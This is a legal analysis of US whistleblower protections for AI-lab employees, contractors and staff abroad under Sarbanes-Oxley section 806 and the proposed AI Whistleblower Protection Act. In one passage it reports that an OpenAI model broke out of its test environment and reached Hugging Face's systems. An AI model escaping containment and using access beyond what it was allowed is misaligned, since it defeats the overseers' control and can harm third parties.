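Employees can also lose coverage when their company delists its securities. In *Stone v. Instrumentation Laboratory* (2007), the judge dismissed an employee's blacklisting claim because the company had delisted its securities before the alleged blacklisting. Twitter's staff lost their coverage when Elon Musk took the company private in 2022. Twitter, now X, became part of xAI in 2025, so its current staff should have regained coverage when SpaceX listed its shares.

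### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

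The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

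OpenAI had no registered securities on October 9, only a confidential draft registration statement, so the researchers would almost certainly fail section 806's employer test, and a judge would not need to decide who is right. Microsoft's stake doesn't change that, and neither will a listing in 2027. A senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, would almost certainly fail the same test. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies.

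If OpenAI had listed its shares in September, the three researchers would have passed the employer test but faced other difficulties. The first is that METR is not among the recipients of reports listed in section 806. The researchers may have better prospects under California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees of private companies who report suspected breaches of law to a manager or to the government.

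### The criminal ban on retaliation

Section 1107 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, now 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), applies to every employer, listed or private. It makes it a crime to knowingly harm anyone, with intent to retaliate, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. The harm can include interfering with the person's job or livelihood. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

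So if Petrie works for a private lab, tells an FBI agent that her employer is defrauding its investors, and loses her job for it, the manager who fired her may have committed a felony. Her message to the manager would not be enough, because he is not a law enforcement officer. The information must also be true, whereas section 806 protects an employee who is reasonably mistaken.

The greater weakness is that Petrie can't enforce it. As Lechner and colleagues explain, enforcement belongs to the Justice Department, and the victim can't sue under the section. A prosecutor has to take up the case and prove retaliation beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard when the company has a file of poor performance reviews. Prosecutors seem to have rarely used the section against employers.

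Section 1513(e) offers employees one narrow way into civil court, though it is not realistic for most of them. Retaliation that violates the section is among the crimes that can support a suit under RICO, the federal racketeering law, which allows triple damages. Michael DeGuelle, a tax accountant at the privately owned household-products company S.C. Johnson, sued on this basis after reporting what he believed was tax fraud. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed his claim to proceed because the retaliation and the alleged fraud could together form the "pattern" of crimes that RICO requires. He eventually lost because a state court had already decided important facts against him.

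### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would remove the employer test almost entirely. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. It defines an employer as any person or business engaged in commerce that pays someone for work, so it would cover private labs on the same terms as listed ones. It would protect current employees, former workers and independent contractors.

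The bill would also protect an employee who reports any breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Petrie would not have to connect the false figure to fraud. Employees could report to much the same people and bodies as under section 806. An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation for other losses.

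Supporters say that AI workers see dangers first and that the worst dangers may not be illegal yet. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that an employee who foresaw this and warned the government might have had no protection, because she could not have named a law that anyone was breaking. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for particular industries before, including one for nuclear energy in 1978.

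One objection is that the bill covers much more than its title suggests. If a trucking firm's AI scheduling software kept drivers on the road longer than federal law allows, that would count as an "AI violation". The bill's definition of an artificial system excludes common products such as word processors, but that would not exempt the trucking firm. Congress may well want to protect the firm's dispatchers too, but it would then be writing something close to a general whistleblower law for any business that uses AI.

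A danger is also harder to judge than a lie. Petrie can show that 9 percent became 2 percent, but an engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may work beside ten equally qualified people who disagree. A company could face a lawsuit whenever it dismissed the one who objected. Supporters reply that the "substantial and specific danger" standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. That is a fair answer, although the standard has rarely been tested on risks as disputed as those of a new AI model.

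Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want the bill to pass, but they make some of the most detailed criticisms of it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response in its defense. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, and to protect researchers at outside organizations who test a lab's models without being paid by the lab.

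The bill also has a gap on equity, which it does not mention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to compensate. They propose one sentence that would expressly define clawing back equity as retaliation.

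Unless Congress adds a longer period, the bill would apparently give an AI worker 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, half the time that section 806 allows. The 90-day limit comes from the aviation whistleblower law, whose complaint procedure the bill borrows. Gitau and colleagues describe a limit of six years from the retaliation, or three years from discovering the facts, but those limits apply to the lawsuit, which an employee can file only after she has complained to the Department.

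The bill might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers either. It would have covered OpenAI as an employer, and it might have protected any warnings they gave their managers. But METR is not a regulator, and the bill has no provision for reports to outside evaluators.

BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists the last action on the bill as its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization act. If the bill does not become law, on its own or as part of the defense act, before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

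## AI staff who work outside the United States

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is a covered employer through Alphabet, but its London staff will seldom be able to use section 806. Courts have nearly always held that the section protects only people who work in the United States. The same limit applies to an Anthropic engineer in Tokyo.

### The presumption against foreign reach

Section 806 does not mention geography. Its geographic limit comes from the way judges read American statutes in general. They presume that Congress legislates only for American territory unless it clearly indicates otherwise, because Congress usually has domestic conditions in mind and because applying a statute to American companies abroad could conflict with the laws of the countries where they operate. In 1991 the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to reject a discrimination claim by an American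 citizen who had worked for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the discrimination law later that year to cover such people, but it has never made a similar change to section 806.

In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), the D.C. Circuit took the current two-step test from two Supreme Court cases, *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) and *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A judge first asks whether the statute gives "a clear, affirmative indication" that it applies abroad. If it does not, the judge identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates and the people it protects, and asks where the conduct relevant to that focus took place. The claim can go ahead if that conduct took place in the United States and fails if it took place abroad, regardless of where other conduct occurred.

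*Morrison* shows how strict the second step can be. Investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares on an Australian exchange sued in the United States for fraud. The Court decided that the securities law in question focused on share purchases rather than deception. The investors lost because they had bought their shares in Australia, even though some of the alleged deception took place in the United States.

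### Whether Congress meant section 806 to apply abroad

Ruben Carnero, an Argentine citizen, worked for the Argentine and Brazilian subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, a medical equipment maker based in Massachusetts. Argentine law governed his contract, and he was paid in pesos. He told supervisors at the parent company that its Latin American businesses were creating false invoices and inflating their sales, and he lost his two jobs in August 2002 and April 2003.

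In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (2006), the First Circuit ruled against Carnero, who had reported the kind of accounting fraud that section 806 was written for, at a company listed in New York. The judges conceded that fraud in a foreign subsidiary can hurt American investors as much as fraud at home, but they found no sign that Congress had considered foreign workplaces. The senators who backed section 806 had talked about gaps in state law, especially in Texas. Congress gave the Labor Department only 60 days to investigate a complaint and no powers to do so abroad. Section 1107 of the same Act, a criminal ban on retaliation, expressly applies outside the United States, so Congress knew how to write such a rule. Carnero also wanted his job back, which would have required an American judge to order an Argentine company to employ an Argentine. According to WilmerHale's *Recent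 Rulings Increase Clarity on SOX Whistleblower Law*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that June.

Eleven years later, two of the three Administrative Review Board members who decided *Blanchard v. Exelis Systems Corporation* (2017) took the opposite view. They pointed out that section 806 covers every company with registered securities, including foreign ones. One of them, Joanne Royce, added that some of the frauds the section lists, such as wire fraud, can be committed across borders.

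The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Garvey*. A foreign company can retaliate against someone in California, so covering foreign companies does not mean the section covers foreign workplaces. The reach of the fraud laws does not matter because an employee does not have to prove fraud, only that she reasonably believed it had occurred. The court also relied on the timing of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed within a month of *Morrison*. The Act expressly gave the SEC and the Justice Department power to bring some securities fraud cases over conduct abroad. It also amended section 806 to add subsidiaries but said nothing about foreign workplaces, which was probably not an oversight. The court did not defer to the Labor Department, so the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end such deference does not weaken the ruling.

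### Fraud or employment

An employee abroad can still win at the second step if the section's focus is fraud on American investors. The ARB leaned toward that view for several years. In *Blanchard*, Royce relied on a Labor Department judge who had read the Senate debates and found that nobody described section 806 as mainly a labor law. The senators treated protecting workers as a way to get insiders to expose fraud. The Senate committee's report supports that reading.

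The ARB changed its position in September 2019. Hu worked for a foreign subsidiary of PTC, an American software company, and alleged that PTC had ordered his dismissal and that the misconduct he reported had affected PTC's accounts. According to a case digest from the U.S. Department of Labor (2019), the ARB held that the Act's broad purpose did not determine whether section 806 covered him, because that section regulates how companies treat their employees. The "key factor" was therefore the employee's "permanent or principal worksite", and Hu's was abroad. Later that month, the ARB rejected a claim by a Citigroup employee in Mexico, although the fraud he alleged involved an account in the United States.

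The D.C. Circuit agreed that section 806 focuses on employment relationships. Christopher Garvey, an American lawyer, worked for Morgan Stanley in Tokyo from 2006 and in Hong Kong from 2011, where Hong Kong law governed his contract. He told superiors in New York about suspected insider trading, market manipulation and tax fraud. He resigned in February 2016 after what he described as a pay cut and a blunt recommendation to find another job. The court held that the place of work and the terms of the contract are "critically important", and both tied Garvey's employment to Hong Kong.

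### Decisions made at an American head office

Garvey argued that executives in the United States had directed the retaliation against him. The court answered that "general corporate activity", such as making decisions, is not enough to make a claim domestic. Head offices regularly make decisions about foreign staff, so if those decisions were enough, section 806 would apply to most foreign employees of American companies.

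When employees work abroad, courts applying section 806 look at where the employee felt the effect of the dismissal. This is the least convincing part of the case law. If section 806 regulates retaliation, the relevant conduct could well be the employer's decision to dismiss, and a manager who makes that decision in California has acted in California. The courts have a practical reason for their approach, since an order to reinstate someone in Hong Kong interferes with Hong Kong's labor market wherever the decision was made. But an award of back pay against the American parent would interfere much less.

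The argument about American investors is easier to answer after *Morrison*, where the complaint rested entirely on harm to investors and the case still failed. Nutt (2006), in *Carnero v. Boston Scientific Corporation*, argued that the First Circuit could logically have reached the opposite result by applying a different test, which asks whether the conduct had effects in the United States. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* called the *Garvey* opinion careful but said it revealed a gap in protection at American firms with foreign operations. An AI company could use that gap to keep its most awkward safety tests outside section 806 by running them abroad, for example in London.

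### Remote work and the rulings of 2025

The Ninth Circuit matters most to AI companies because it hears federal appeals from California. Tayo Daramola, a Canadian, worked remotely from Canada for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary and said that Oracle had retaliated after he reported suspected fraud involving one of its software products. According to Justia's *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* (2024), the court affirmed the dismissal of his claims under both section 806 and the Dodd-Frank Act. His claims under California law had failed in the district court for the same reason. A column in the Atoll Times reports that he had argued that all his work for Oracle went through a server in California. Many AI engineers abroad could make the same argument about the computing clusters they use, but it will probably fail for them too.

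The Ninth Circuit left some room for argument. SHRM's *Whistleblower Protections Unavailable Outside US* notes that the court relied on where most of the relevant conduct took place, and that the link to the United States depends on the context of each case.

In March 2025, a federal judge in Washington State refused to dismiss a section 806 claim by Smith, an American citizen who worked in South Korea on money-laundering controls for the online retailer Coupang. Smith had identified transactions with Iranian entities and pushed the company to disclose them to the SEC. Proskauer's *Washington Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss SOX Whistleblower Claim* (2025) describes his employer as a South Korean subsidiary, while his own lawyers, Outten & Golden (2025), describe it as an American one. The judge considered Smith's citizenship, the law governing his contract, where his supervisors were and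 where he worked, and found that the employment relationship was centered in the United States. Smith had yet to prove his claim at that stage. Proskauer, which represents employers, thinks the decision may turn out to be an outlier.

Two months later, a judge in the District of Columbia dismissed a claim by Jefferson, who ran cybersecurity systems at an American military base in Germany for SAIC, a publicly traded contractor. He had told management that the company was using incorrect metrics in its reports, a complaint similar to Petrie's. According to Proskauer's *DC District Court Dismisses SOX Whistleblower Retaliation Claim*, he lost because he lived and worked abroad and American law did not govern his contract.

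In 2017, the Administrative Review Board (ARB) let a claim proceed from Gary Blanchard, an American security supervisor at Bagram, the American air base in Afghanistan. The ARB later abandoned the theory that section 806 applies abroad, but it still approved the result in Blanchard's case, treating Bagram as in effect American territory. After Jefferson's case, an AI contractor's employee on a foreign base cannot rely on the same treatment.

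### Reports about foreign law

An employee abroad can also lose a section 806 claim because of what they reported. William Villanueva managed the Colombian subsidiary of Core Laboratories, a Dutch company listed in New York. He objected that the group was cheating the Colombian tax authorities by shifting 10 percent of some contract revenue to an affiliate that had done none of the work. He refused to sign the tax returns, and the company dismissed him in April 2008.

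In *Villanueva v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2014), the Fifth Circuit expressly declined to decide whether section 806 applies abroad, though the case is often cited as a decision about foreign workers. Villanueva lost because he had reported breaches of Colombian law, and the six violations listed in section 806 are all breaches of American law. His nine-page complaint to OSHA mentioned that executives in Houston had used mail, e-mail and telephones, which might have suggested mail or wire fraud, but the court thought one passing reference was not enough.

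The same reasoning would apply to an engineer in San Francisco who reports only that her employer has broken the European Union's AI Act. She would need to explain why she also believed the company was committing one of the violations listed in section 806, for example by lying to investors about its compliance.

### A DeepMind researcher in London

Suppose a DeepMind researcher in London tells her manager that Alphabet has given its investors a false figure for a model's safety tests, and her managers fire her for it. A judge would almost certainly dismiss her section 806 claim, because she and the managers who fired her work in London and her contract is presumably English.

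In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are reporting, in the public interest, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the wrongdoing happened abroad. This may protect a safety researcher in London better than section 806, because she does not have to connect a dangerous model to fraud. If she reported to the FBI, the American criminal ban on retaliation in section 1107 would also apply, even though she works in London.

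If a vice president in California decides to dismiss her and the London office only delivers the letter, she has a better argument, but she probably still loses, since Hu and Garvey both made that argument and failed. The D.C. Circuit did say that section 806 might apply where an overseas employee's relationship with the American parent is "so intertwined" that the claim is really domestic, but it did not say what that would take. A contract with an American company under California law, daily supervision from California, and long periods of work there would all help her, but a single decision by an executive would not be enough.

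### A posting of a few months

Petrie works in San Francisco for a covered company, which sends her to its London office for four months to test a new model. She reports the false figure in her second month, and the company dismisses her in her third.

None of the appeals court rulings above squarely decides this case. In a footnote to *Carnero*, the First Circuit left open the question of a US-based employee on a temporary assignment overseas, and the ARB made a similar reservation in Villanueva's case. The ARB's later test favors Petrie because her permanent worksite is still San Francisco. Her contract is also still American. She should be protected even though she was in London when she made the report and received the letter.

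Her position gets weaker the longer she is posted abroad. Companies often move staff onto a local contract when a temporary assignment becomes indefinite. If Petrie signs one, with a British salary and English law, her case starts to resemble that of Garvey, whose American citizenship did not help him. This does not happen after a fixed number of months. An employee who expects to come back should keep her American contract and ask the company to confirm by letter that her permanent job is still the one in San Francisco.

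### A foreign citizen in San Francisco

An Indian engineer who works at Anthropic's San Francisco office has the same rights under section 806 as an American colleague there. The section does not mention nationality. In Garvey's case, a Labor Department judge called citizenship "less critical, if not irrelevant", according to Mondaq's *DOL Decision Confirms Extraterritorial Limits of SOX Whistleblower Provision*. The same reasoning that counted against Garvey, an American in Hong Kong, helps a foreigner who works in California.

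An engineer working in San Francisco on an H-1B, a common work visa in the industry, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. She may therefore have to leave well before her 180-day deadline to complain to OSHA. Leaving should not end her claim, because she was working in San Francisco when the company dismissed her, but it would make reinstatement harder, since she would need a new visa to return. A manager who threatens to withdraw her visa sponsorship because she reported fraud may already have broken the law, since section 806 forbids threats as well as dismissals.

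## Employees of contractors after Lawson v. FMR

AI companies get much of their labor from suppliers. Outside firms write and grade answers for training models, agencies supply engineers for a few months at a time, and accountants check the books. Most of these suppliers are private, so section 806 does not cover their employees on the basis of the supplier's own securities. It can still cover them because it forbids retaliation by any "contractor" of a covered company, as well as by the company itself. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this ban protects a contractor's own employees. The Court did not decide how far the protection extends, and trial judges have since interpreted it narrowly.

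### The mutual funds without employees

A mutual fund pools many investors' money to buy shares or bonds. Fidelity's funds must file reports with the SEC, which makes them covered companies, but like almost all American mutual funds they have no employees. The funds pay private companies in the FMR group, which runs the Fidelity business, to choose the investments and write the reports to shareholders.

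Jackie Lawson worked for FMR for 14 years and became a senior director of finance. She objected to accounting methods that she believed overstated the cost of running the funds, which could have led investors to pay higher fees. She said FMR then punished her repeatedly until she had no real choice but to leave. Jonathan Zang, a portfolio manager with eight years at FMR, said the company fired him for pointing out inaccuracies in a draft registration statement for some of the funds, as Hamilton and Waltemath (2014) report in *S. Ct.: SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company's private contractors*.

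The trial court let both claims go ahead because it read section 806 as protecting a contractor's employees who report violations "relating to fraud against shareholders". The First Circuit reversed in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2012). It interpreted "an employee" to mean an employee of the public company. On that reading, an accounting firm may not punish an Alphabet employee for reporting fraud at Alphabet, but may fire its own accountant for the same report.

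The First Circuit relied partly on the subsection's heading, "Whistleblower protection for employees of publicly traded companies". Later in 2012, in another case, the Labor Department's ARB took the opposite view on the question, which affected millions of workers.

### Ginsburg's reading of "an employee"

The Supreme Court reversed the First Circuit on March 4, 2014, by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the main opinion, started with the text of section 806, which provides that "no ... contractor ... may discharge ... an employee". In ordinary English, that means the contractor's own employee. The section also lists demotion and suspension, which, like dismissal, are things an employer does to its own staff. An outside law firm, for example, cannot demote an engineer at Microsoft. Under FMR's reading, the ban on retaliation by contractors would have applied to almost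 nothing.

FMR had one example of a contractor that punishes other companies' employees, a specialist hired to carry out layoffs, like George Clooney's character in the film *Up in the Air*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Coverage of SOX whistleblower protection is no longer Up in the Air*, Ginsburg replied that such a specialist does not decide whom to dismiss. The company that decides is liable anyway, so Congress had no reason to add "contractor" to the statute to cover the specialist. She gave the heading little weight because so much of the text conflicted with it. She also pointed to the aviation law on which Congress had modeled section 806, which the Labor Department already read as protecting the employees of airlines' contractors.

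Ginsburg also argued from the statute's purpose. Enron's outside accountants had taken part in the fraud and its cover-up, and the Senate committee had worried about them as much as about Enron's own officers. The argument was even stronger for mutual funds, because only FMR's employees could see a fraud on Fidelity's investors. On FMR's reading, section 806 would have applied to the funds without protecting anybody who worked on them. The dissenters answered that regulators can discipline accountants and lawyers who behave badly, which Ginsburg called "cold comfort" to someone who has lost her job for trying to obey the law.

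Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's reading of the text but did not endorse her use of legislative history.

The ruling allowed Lawson to continue her case, but Orrick's *Laying Down the Law(son)* reports that a federal jury in Massachusetts later found for Fidelity.

### The babysitter and the limits

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito, thought the majority had given section 806 "a stunning reach". The statute lists contractors alongside a covered company's officers and employees, so if "an employee" can mean the employee of anyone on that list, it includes people who work in the home of a shop assistant. Sotomayor gave the example of a babysitter whose employer has a job at the local Walmart. If the parent stopped employing the babysitter for voicing concern that the family's teenage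 son had joined in an internet fraud, the babysitter could bring a federal case.

The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *A Look at the Concurring and Dissenting Opinions* gives a second version, in which the babysitter can sue a checkout clerk at PetSmart, then a public company, but not one at Petco, then private. The ABA Journal quotes another of Sotomayor's examples, which is closer to ordinary business. A small firm that cleans the local Starbucks demotes an employee after she reports that a different client, a private company, has mailed the firm a fraudulent invoice. Starbucks has no part in the invoice or the demotion.

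Sotomayor's examples are a serious objection because section 806's list of violations includes mail fraud and wire fraud, which together cover almost any dishonest scheme that uses the post or the internet. She considered the text "deeply ambiguous" and would have used the headings to settle its meaning.

Ginsburg thought the danger was mostly theoretical. The Labor Department had protected contractors' employees for almost a decade, and FMR could not name one who had brought a claim unrelated to shareholder fraud. She also described two limits that the government's lawyers had proposed:

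- A company is a "contractor" only if it performs its contract over "a significant period of time".
- The employee's report must concern the contractor "fulfilling its role as a contractor for the public company", and not its other business.

The cleaner in Sotomayor's example would lose under the limit on the contractor's role. But Ginsburg did not adopt either limit. She did not need to, because Lawson and Zang had reported problems with the funds FMR managed.

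Only four justices supported that part of the opinion. Scalia and Thomas rejected any such limit, which Scalia said had "no basis whatsoever in the statute's text". They thought the law protects anyone who works for a contractor and reports a listed kind of fraud to a listed recipient. The three dissenters read the law much more narrowly. The proposed limits therefore had no majority, although at least seven of the nine justices were open to limiting the statute's words in some way.

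Employers' lawyers were unhappy with the result. Orrick's *Babysitters at the Gate* (2014) complained that nobody before the Court had argued for a reading this broad, and that the Court had left the lower courts to decide its limits. The law firm Littler pointed out that the word "subcontractor" extends the ban even to firms that serve only private companies, if one of those companies works for a public company.

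### What trial judges did with the limits

Lawson does not seem to have led to many lawsuits by babysitters. Trial judges soon treated the government's suggestions as if they were law, and in one respect went beyond them.

Leo Gibney worked for Evolution Marketing Research, a private firm in Pennsylvania that did market research for the drug company Merck. Under the contract, Merck paid a professional fee that covered collecting and processing data, and it separately reimbursed some outside costs. Gibney, who ran one of the Merck projects, said Evolution was hiring other firms to do the data work and billing Merck for them as "other" costs, so that Merck paid twice. In November 2011 he complained to Evolution's chief operating officer and its general counsel. Evolution dismissed him two days later.

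In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research, LLC* (Tucker, 2014), decided three months after *Lawson*, the court dismissed Gibney's claim. Judge Petrese Tucker called it a "close question". Merck's shareholders would ultimately bear the inflated costs, just as the funds' investors would have borne the costs that Lawson complained about. But Merck was the victim of the alleged fraud and had not committed it. Tucker also thought that mutual funds were a special case, because everyone who might expose a fraud at a fund works for somebody else, while Merck has many employees of its own. A month earlier, OSHA had also found that section 806 did not cover Evolution.

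Mary Anthony had worked for 25 years at Tronco Financial Group, a private firm near Albany that sold mutual funds and other investments for Northwestern Mutual. Her job was to make sure Tronco's salespeople followed the rules. From 2012 she reported that some were taking trades without the right registration or keeping forms they had filled in beforehand, and that one had traded in a client's account without speaking to the client. Alexander Tronco, the managing partner, fired her in February 2013 and, according to her complaint, admitted he did so because she kept reporting violations.

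In *Anthony v. The Northwestern Mutual Life Insurance Company et al* (Kahn, 2015), Anthony lost even though she had a confession of retaliation, which is rare in such cases. Judge Lawrence Kahn drew two requirements from *Lawson* and *Gibney*. The report must relate to the services the contractor provides to the public company, and the fraud must be the public company's, whether it acts by itself or through contractors. Kahn said this restricted section 806 to people who are "functionally acting as an employee of a public company". Anthony supervised Tronco's salespeople, who served customers buying the funds. She did no work for the funds and did not accuse them of wrongdoing. She appealed, but the case list in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act, § 806* shows that the parties agreed to withdraw the appeal that December, so the appeals court never ruled on Kahn's test.

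Ann Marie Reyher's connection to a public company was weaker. She had more than twenty years' experience as an accountant when she joined the Philadelphia office of Grant Thornton, a large accounting firm, in January 2016. She soon objected to the tax affairs of four clients. She said the head of one group of businesses drove expensive cars for personal use and charged them to a foundation. A partner told her to "stop asking questions", and after seven weeks the firm dismissed her as "disruptive". She had taken care to describe the practices as bank, mail, wire or shareholder fraud, which is nearly the wording of the statute.

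In *Reyher v. Grant Thornton, LLP* (Brody, 2017), Judge Anita Brody wrote that the firm's public clients were "little more than a coincidence" in Reyher's case. Reyher did not claim to have done any work for them, and her own four clients were almost certainly private. She had sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which at the time seemed to let some people with a section 806 complaint go straight to federal court. The Supreme Court ended that option in 2018 for employees who have not reported to the SEC, but Brody's reading of section 806 is still useful to employers.

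In *Baskett v. Autonomous Research* (2018), a compliance officer at a financial research firm complained that the firm did not supervise its research as required by the SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, and that some reports lacked the correct disclaimers. According to a U.S. Department of Labor digest, a New York judge dismissed her section 806 claim because she had complained about the firm, not about fraud by a public company or on its shareholders. The digest also quotes *Brown v. Colonial Savings* (2017), in which a Texas court rejected a claim because the alleged fraud was "too far removed" from any harm to a public company's shareholders.

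Anthony and Baskett both said their employers had broken SEC rules, and breaking any SEC rule is one of the six listed violations. At a covered company, reports like theirs would at least have been on a protected subject. These judges therefore give a contractor's employee less protection than they give a covered company's employee, although the statute uses the same words for both.

### Whose fraud it has to be

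The requirement that the public company itself commit the fraud is the hardest part of these rulings to defend. Lawson accused FMR, the Fidelity funds' contractor, of using accounting methods that could increase what the funds' investors paid it. She did not accuse the funds of cheating anyone. Ginsburg wrote that without protection, a contractor's employees could face retaliation for exposing a fraud against the public company's investors, "even a scheme engineered entirely by the contractor".

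Kahn's test leaves some room for this, because a fund with no employees can act only through its contractors. But a judge who took his words literally might ask whether the public company knew about the fraud, and in the scheme Ginsburg described, it might have known nothing. An article in the National Law Review argues that *Anthony* is wrong to exclude employees who report only the contractor's own violations of securities law, and that any limit should come from the statute's text and Congress's intent. Scalia would presumably have agreed that a limit should come from the text, which doesn't require the public company to be the wrongdoer.

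On the other side, it would be strange if section 806 applied to every dishonest invoice to a listed company. Nearly all large private businesses sell something to a listed company. Tucker was right that a law meant to protect investors would then become a general whistleblower law, and a worker's rights would, oddly, depend on who her employer's customers were.

A better test would be whether the fraud was likely to deceive or cheat the public company's investors, regardless of who devised it. The claims in *Lawson* meet this test because the funds' investors paid the fees. A claim by an employee whose firm falsified a figure that Microsoft then gave to its shareholders would also meet it, even if Microsoft didn't know the figure was false. Gibney's claim is still a close case. He had not alleged that Merck's accounts were wrong, since Merck really had paid the inflated bills, and the only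 harm to shareholders was that Merck had less money. No court has to adopt this test, but it fits the facts of *Lawson* better than one that depends on the public company's guilt.

Trial courts in Pennsylvania and New York dismissed all four of these claims before trial. A judge in San Francisco may find the rulings persuasive but does not have to follow them. For now, a contractor's employee can expect her employer to cite all four.

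### Data labelers and agency staff

Data-labeling firms pay people to sort, write and grade the material that AI companies use to train and test models. Suppose a covered company hires such a firm for a year to grade its AI assistant's answers to medical questions, then puts the resulting accuracy figure in a presentation to investors.

If a manager at the company asks the firm to change failing grades to passing ones before the presentation, a grader who raises an objection with her supervisor has a strong case. Much like a junior accountant at Arthur Andersen, she saw the fraud while doing the work the company had hired her firm to do, and the company was deceiving its own shareholders.

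Now suppose that only the firm is dishonest. To save money, it has a cheap chatbot grade the answers, passes the grades off as doctors' work, and sends the company an accuracy figure that is far too high. The company gives the figure to investors in good faith. Ginsburg's remark about schemes engineered by the contractor should help the grader. The firm will reply that it wanted the client's money and never thought about the client's shareholders, which makes the case look more like Gibney's. The grader would have a stronger case if she had told her supervisor that the figure was going to investors.

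If the firm has simply billed for hours that nobody worked, *Gibney* is directly against her.

Many graders have a further problem because they live in countries such as Kenya or the Philippines. Section 806 seldom protects people who work abroad, and *Lawson* did not change that.

Agency workers are usually in a better position. An engineer paid by a staffing agency may work at Google for a year, attend the same meetings as its employees and use the same data. She is a clear example of someone "functionally acting as an employee of a public company". The agency is the contractor, and its role is to provide her labor, so a fraud she sees while working at Google falls within that role.

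Google, rather than the agency, will often want an agency worker gone. A Google manager may ask the agency to end her assignment, and the agency may then have no other work for her. She can try to bring claims against both companies. The agency is her employer and, as a contractor, is covered by section 806's ban on retaliation. Google is a covered company, and the Labor Department's definition of an employee is broad enough to include her. Ginsburg's opinion also supports a claim against Google, because she wrote that section 806 does not limit protection to the employees "of a designated employer". The worker should name both companies in her OSHA complaint, since she may not find out for months who made the decision.

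The duration limit should not exclude employees of a firm with a year-long contract. It could exclude employees of a company that spends one weekend labeling images, but none of the reported rulings described above depended on the limit, and it is unclear how long "a significant period" is.

A supplier can also come under section 806 solely because its client becomes a covered company. When Anthropic became one on November 18, 2026, firms working for it under long contracts became contractors of a covered company the same day. A grader at one of these firms who had no claim in October may have one in December, and her employer may well be unaware of the change.

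### Auditors and their secretaries

Accountants and lawyers are the contractors Congress had most clearly in mind. If an accountant at a private firm audits a listed AI company and tells a partner that the company is hiding losses on its data centers, the accountant has about as good a claim as a contractor's employee can have. The claim is no weaker if the accounting firm is a partnership with no shares to sell.

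A contractor's employee may have no protection for reporting fraud unrelated to the contractor's public clients. Orrick gave the example of an accountant's secretary who reports that his boss has submitted false expense claims. Scalia would have protected the secretary, while Ginsburg left the question open. *Reyher* suggests that he would now lose, because his report, like Reyher's, has no connection to the firm's public clients.

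An employee with a good claim to coverage can still lose over the reason for the dismissal. Mauro Botta, an auditor at PricewaterhouseCoopers, complained to the SEC about the firm's audits of listed companies and lost his job. Unlike the four cases above, his went to trial, but in July 2021 the judge found that the firm had dismissed him for a reason other than his complaint.

### METR at Anthropic

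On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is now a covered company, and METR may be its contractor.

Suppose that one of the six finds that Anthropic has given investors a false figure from a safety test. (The whole example is invented.) She tells her supervisor at METR, and METR dismisses her because it is afraid of losing its access. Most of the questions a judge would ask about her case are easy to answer. The arrangement has lasted for months, she found the problem while doing the work it was set up for, and the public company itself committed the fraud. She reported to her own supervisor, so she does not face the difficulty of a lab employee who takes concerns to METR.

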